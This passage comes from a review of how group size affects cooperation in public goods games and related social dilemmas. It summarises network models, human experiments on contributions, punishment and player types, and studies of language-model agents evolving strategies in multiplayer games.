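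Chen and colleagues and Pinheiro and colleagues both kept r/n constant at similar values, but reached opposite conclusions about groups of ten. Their players used different rules, and All-or-None players respond far more strongly to one defection than generous players do. Otsubo and colleagues also showed that a constant r/n does not guarantee cooperation when r/n is low and the payoff curve has a step. A constant r/n also does not solve the problem of getting cooperation started, because the critical mass of strict reciprocators rises with group size under either way of scaling the payoffs.

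The two network results conflict for reasons unrelated to how r changes with n. Wang and Su's condition applies to weak selection. In the lattice simulations, the required r kept falling as groups grew and showed no sign of approaching the well-mixed value of r = n. But when players earned payoffs only from the group centred on them, the required r was lowest at an intermediate group size.

*Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* attributes the lattice's unusual behaviour to the way ordinary networks represent groups. Players who are not neighbours still meet in the same games, which links them indirectly. When hyperlinks define the groups instead, behaviour approaches that of a well-mixed population as groups grow. Whether larger groups help cooperation on a network therefore depends partly on how the modeller defines the groups.

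## What people and artificial agents do in groups of different sizes

Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested whether people behave differently when a larger group gains more from each contribution than when it shares the same benefit among more members. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave each person 10 cents and had them play once with strangers. Some played a linear public goods game, in which each contribution returned half its value to every member. Others played an n-person prisoner's dilemma, in which a player could give up the 10 cents so that the other members shared 30 cents.

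| Game | Group size n | Participants | Each member ends with, if all cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 62 | 20 cents | People gave 39% of their money |
| Public goods game | 40 | 66 | 200 cents | People gave 69% of their money |
| n-person prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 75 | 30 cents | 41% cooperated |
| n-person prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 78 | 30 cents | 26% cooperated |

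In the public goods game, a player gains 5 cents by keeping the 10 cents instead of contributing it, whatever the group size. A smaller gain from keeping the money therefore cannot explain why people gave more in the larger group. But a contribution gives the other members 15 cents in total in a group of four and 195 cents in a group of forty, so the result is consistent with people caring how much they benefit others.

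In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 10 cents and gives the others 30 cents in total at both sizes, so only the number of people sharing the 30 cents changes. Barcelo and Capraro conclude that size by itself makes people less cooperative, and that larger groups cooperate more only when the benefit grows with group size. The evidence for the decline is weaker than for the increase in the public goods game. If size had no effect, a decline that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the increase. The decline may also occur only between pairs and larger groups. Barcelo and Capraro cite a repeated game with the same cost and benefit at every size, in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five cooperated about equally.

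Two economic models of unselfish behaviour each explain only half of these results. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, people dislike unequal payoffs, which predicts the decline in the prisoner's dilemma but no change in the public goods game. In a simple version of Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's model, people weigh their own payoff against the group's total, which predicts the change in the public goods game but none in the prisoner's dilemma. Capraro's own model assumes that players forecast what would happen if everyone acted as one team. It gets both directions right but the amounts wrong. For example, it predicts no cooperation in the group of eleven.

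### When extra contributions stop helping

Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, had 1,195 people play a single round of a game in groups of 3 to 100, with twelve group sizes in all. Cooperating cost a player 10 cents. The first ten cooperators each gave every group member 5 cents, and any further cooperators added nothing.

Cooperation was highest in groups of 15. It rose by about 1.9 percentage points per additional member between 3 and 15 members, an estimated 22 points in total, and fell by about 0.18 points per member between 15 and 100, an estimated 15 points in total. A peak above ten members is not surprising, because a group with some defectors needs more than ten members to reach ten cooperators.

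The evidence for a peak is weaker than these numbers suggest. Capraro and Barcelo split the data at a group size of 15 because cooperation was highest there, which makes it easier to find a decline in larger groups. When they fitted a single curve to all twelve group sizes, they found no significant effect of size. Field studies also point to a peak, however. Households that monitored the Wolong Nature Reserve in China put in the most effort in groups of intermediate size.

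Pereda and colleagues tested the idea again by having the same people play in groups of different sizes. Spanish volunteers made one decision every two weeks, in groups that shrank from 40 members to 5, and did not learn the results until the end. The benefit levelled off at 10 cooperators for half of the volunteers and at 20 for the other half. Of the 200 people recruited, 107 made every decision.

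Cooperation rose with group size without peaking, and the point at which the benefit levelled off made no difference. In the fitted model, the odds that a person cooperated were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of 5. About half the participants defected every time and about a tenth always cooperated, so the effect came from a minority who changed their choices. But because the largest groups always came first, a gradual loss of goodwill over the four months would have produced the same pattern.

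### Contributions over many rounds

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, they usually contribute around half of their money at first and then give less and less. Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experiments, which Barcelo and Capraro cite, found that larger groups contributed moderately more, though the effect was weakly significant.

*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) reviews the few experiments with groups of 20 or more. In one, larger groups contributed more when the return per contribution was 0.3, but not when it was 0.75. In another, with groups of 30 to 100 people and very low returns, contributions started and declined much as they do in small groups. In a third, with members of the general public in groups of 10, 40 and 100, contributions fell more slowly in the larger groups, while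 the share of free riders stayed the same.

Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues then ran the largest such experiment at the time, comparing a group of 1,000 people with a group of 100. Each person received 10 points a day for 14 days and decided how many to contribute. The multiplication factor r was 10 in both groups, so each point contributed returned 0.1 points to every member of the smaller group and 0.01 points to every member of the larger one.

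Average contributions were indistinguishable between the group of 100 and the group of 1,000. They started at a little under half, rose slightly for about three days and then slowly declined. In both groups, 9% of players gave at least 80% of their points every day. In the group of 100, 15% of players never gave more than 20%, compared with 13% in the group of 1,000.

Theory also predicts little difference between these two sizes. A player who keeps a point gains 0.90 in the smaller group and 0.99 in the larger one. Withholding all 10 points lowers the average contribution by only 0.1 points in a group of 100 and even less in the larger one, so the other members would hardly notice. Individual influence falls mostly as groups grow from 2 to 100 members, a range this experiment did not cover. The experiment also had only one group of each size.

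The way players learned about others' contributions mattered more than group size. Some groups of 100 saw how many people had chosen each contribution, but not the average. By the sixth day, most players in these groups were contributing either everything or nothing. When players saw both the full breakdown and the average, contributions clustered around 60–80%. In a large group, somebody has to summarise the last round, and the summary can change behaviour, whereas models of reciprocity usually assume that everyone knows exactly what happened.

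### Who the players are

Experimenters often classify players by asking them in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. In a meta-analysis of such studies, 61.3% of people were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 19.2% were free riders, who give nothing. Another 10.4% followed the hump-shaped pattern that Otsubo and colleagues modelled.

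If groups form at random from such a population, 65% of pairs contain no free rider. The share falls to 43% for groups of four, 12% for groups of ten and 1.4% for groups of twenty. Any large group is therefore almost certain to include a free rider, and conditional cooperators who respond to the average will gradually reduce their contributions. Contributions can fall even without free riders, because some conditional cooperators give less than the average they respond to.

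Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in earlier experiments that lasted 7 to 30 rounds. They sorted the players into types by the shape of their contributions over time, so two players whose contributions collapsed in different rounds could belong to the same type. For each type, they then estimated how often players switched between intending to cooperate and intending to defect.

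In ten-round games, they found stable free riders, stable cooperators, and players whose contributions declined gradually. Another type began close to full cooperation, then stopped cooperating abruptly and permanently, much as Joshi's strict reciprocators do. The least expected type, which they call Switchers, made up 21.4% of all participants. Switchers changed intention almost every second round and responded only weakly to what others did.

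Hausladen and colleagues argue that groups should be patient, because a Switcher who defects will often cooperate again soon. In ten-round games, 34% of the players were Switchers, so about four in five randomly formed groups of four would include at least one. Strict reciprocators would therefore usually stop cooperating early because of a defection that might have been temporary.

It is less certain that Switchers have a strategy, because a player who chose an intention at random each round would also change it about half the time. Switchers made up 41% of players in seven-round games, 10% in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games, so many may still have been working out how to play. The types also overlap, since about 27% of participants in ten-round games resembled another type more closely than their own. Most of the ten-round games were played in groups of four, so the study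 cannot establish whether the mix of types changes with group size.

### What punishment does in practice

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of a public goods game at once, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and the return per contribution (0.06 to 0.7). They had 7,100 people play under 360 sets of conditions. Every game with punishment was matched with an otherwise identical game without it.

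In the main experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But players lost money by punishing and being punished, and average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns under full cooperation. A second set of experiments found a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could have been due to chance. Punishment's effect on earnings varied widely with the conditions, from a 43% increase to a 44% decrease.

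Whether players could talk was the best predictor of whether punishment would help. It mattered more than three times as much as the next feature, whether the money started in the common pot or in players' own accounts. Longer games made punishment more useful only if players could communicate. These results fit the argument of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles that punishers need to coordinate first, although the experiment did not test why communication helped.

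In the experiments, the least useful predictor was how much a fine hurts compared with what it costs the punisher, though this ratio matters a great deal in the theory of punishment. Alsobay and colleagues don't single out group size as important either, even though in theory the fines on a defector add up as groups grow. But their statistical model also used each group's earnings without punishment as a predictor. If group size affects cooperation mainly by changing those earnings, its effect would appear in the model as an effect of earnings.

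### What experiments can show about evolution

These experiments record how people decide and learn over a few minutes or, at most, a few months. The participants' strategies do not affect how many descendants they have, and people who play a single game without feedback have nothing to learn from. Participants also bring habits formed in a society with laws, reputations and relatives. A high first contribution shows that people are willing to cooperate with strangers, but not how that willingness evolved.

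Most repeated experiments do not reproduce imitation either, because players do not know what others earn and so cannot copy high earners. Hausladen and colleagues used only experiments in which players learned the others' average contribution, so a player could see that the group was giving less but not who was doing well. Some of Alsobay and colleagues' games did reveal the others' earnings, and punishment in long games with communication was less effective when they did. One possible reason they give is that players lose the motivation to uphold a norm when they see free riders earning more, which is close to what the models assume.

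Experiments are more useful for checking the models' assumptions. Joshi and others asked how reciprocators could spread among defectors, but conditional cooperators are already the majority in experiments, at about 61% in the meta-analysis. In a ten-round linear game with r = 3, that share would be above the critical mass of strict reciprocators in groups of five but below it in groups of ten. Most conditional cooperators, however, are less strict than those reciprocators.

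### Artificial agents in two-player games

Researchers have let AI agents play social dilemmas and then copied or replaced them according to their payoffs, a form of repeated selection that is not possible with people in a laboratory. Most of this work covers only two-player games, so it cannot show how group size affects cooperation.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The population had 24 agents, and successful ones multiplied after each round of matches. The language models almost always survived. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced their payoffs.

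In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026) combined trial-and-error learning with selection between agents. Populations of 100 settled at about 81% cooperation when agents made mistakes 2% of the time, but cooperation collapsed once the error rate exceeded about 15%. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o played on networks for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended on the network and on the language of the agents' instructions (English, French or Hindi).

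A 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes had language models decide how much to give to a partner. After each of ten generations, the better-performing half of the agents survived and advised newcomers, who wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Google's Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), selection may not have caused these changes, because a model's new strategies may tend to be more or less generous than the ones they replace. García and Traulsen raised the same problem about mutation in mathematical models.

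### Artificial agents in groups

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends such tests to a repeated public goods game, but only in groups of three. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied group size and included imitation. They used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies for a player who cared about the group ("collective") or about itself ("selfish"), then turned them into computer programs. The 9,216 programs played 20-round games and received only the number of members who had cooperated in the previous round.

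Many of the collective programs written for the public goods game resembled threshold reciprocators. In groups of four, Claude's and GPT's came closest to cooperating if at least one other member had done so, while Gemini's came closest to requiring all three others to cooperate. When a model's collective and selfish programs played together, cooperation among Claude's and GPT's programs collapsed once only about 40% of the group was collective. Gemini's programs cooperated well even when all of them were selfish.

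Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. Users met in random groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy others with higher payoffs, while a few switched at random. The three games were a public goods game with r fixed at 2, a threshold game in which every member benefits if at least half cooperate, and a game in which players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size.

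| Game | Collective users, n = 4 | Collective users, n = 64 | Welfare, n = 4 | Welfare, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Threshold game | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest. In the public goods game with r = 2, it equals the share of cooperative moves, so cooperation nearly disappeared in groups of 64. In the threshold game, total payoff is lowest when a group misses the threshold by one cooperator, so universal defection scores above zero. Calculated from the game's payoffs, that score is 14% in groups of four and 24% in groups of 64. The larger groups therefore did no better than if everyone had defected, while the smaller ones did much better.

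Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them, by chance, consist entirely of collective programs, and these groups earn far more than others. If 40% of users are collective, about one in 39 random groups of four is entirely collective, but almost no group of 64 is.

In the public goods result, the return per contribution falls from 0.5 in groups of four to 0.03 in groups of 64, so the result does not show how much group size and return each matter. The formula for strict reciprocators gives a rough estimate. In a 20-round game with r = 2, they must make up 30% of the population in groups of four and 95% in groups of 64. If the return stayed at 0.5, they would still need to make up 89% in groups of 64. Most of the programs were less strict, but the comparison suggests that a higher return alone would not have made cooperation easy to establish.

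Willis and colleagues also set the models to use little reasoning, and more reasoning might not lead to more cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models designed to reason at length before answering become free riders in public goods games.

### Population size and fixed habits

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied the population size but kept groups at six players. Each player starts with 40 units. The game lasts ten rounds, and in every round a player can give nothing, two units or four units to a common fund. If the fund ends up below a target of 120 units, all players lose their remaining money with probability p. Reaching the target takes half of the group's money, so it is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.5.

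Five language models played 3,950 games. When all six players were copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although this could only lose them money. In the original experiment with people, by contrast, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

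This makes cooperation among identical models hard to interpret. They may cooperate because the game rewards it, or because they split a target equally by habit. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had contributed about 20 units at zero risk. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payment mattered, these two gave almost nothing at zero risk, but both still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 10%.

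An exact equal split is also fragile. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target. When one of the six was Qwen3-235B, a model that usually contributes nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those who earned more. In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group, so whoever contributes least always earns most. Selection therefore favoured Qwen, which contributed least. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random.

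When a population of 30 formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. The change happened at a population of seven or eight. Stewart and Plotkin found the same contrast in theory, with cooperation least secure when the whole population plays in one group. The winner could change under weak selection or when one of the five models was left out. At a risk of 10%, selection favoured Qwen at both population sizes, although its groups would have earned far more by contributing nothing.
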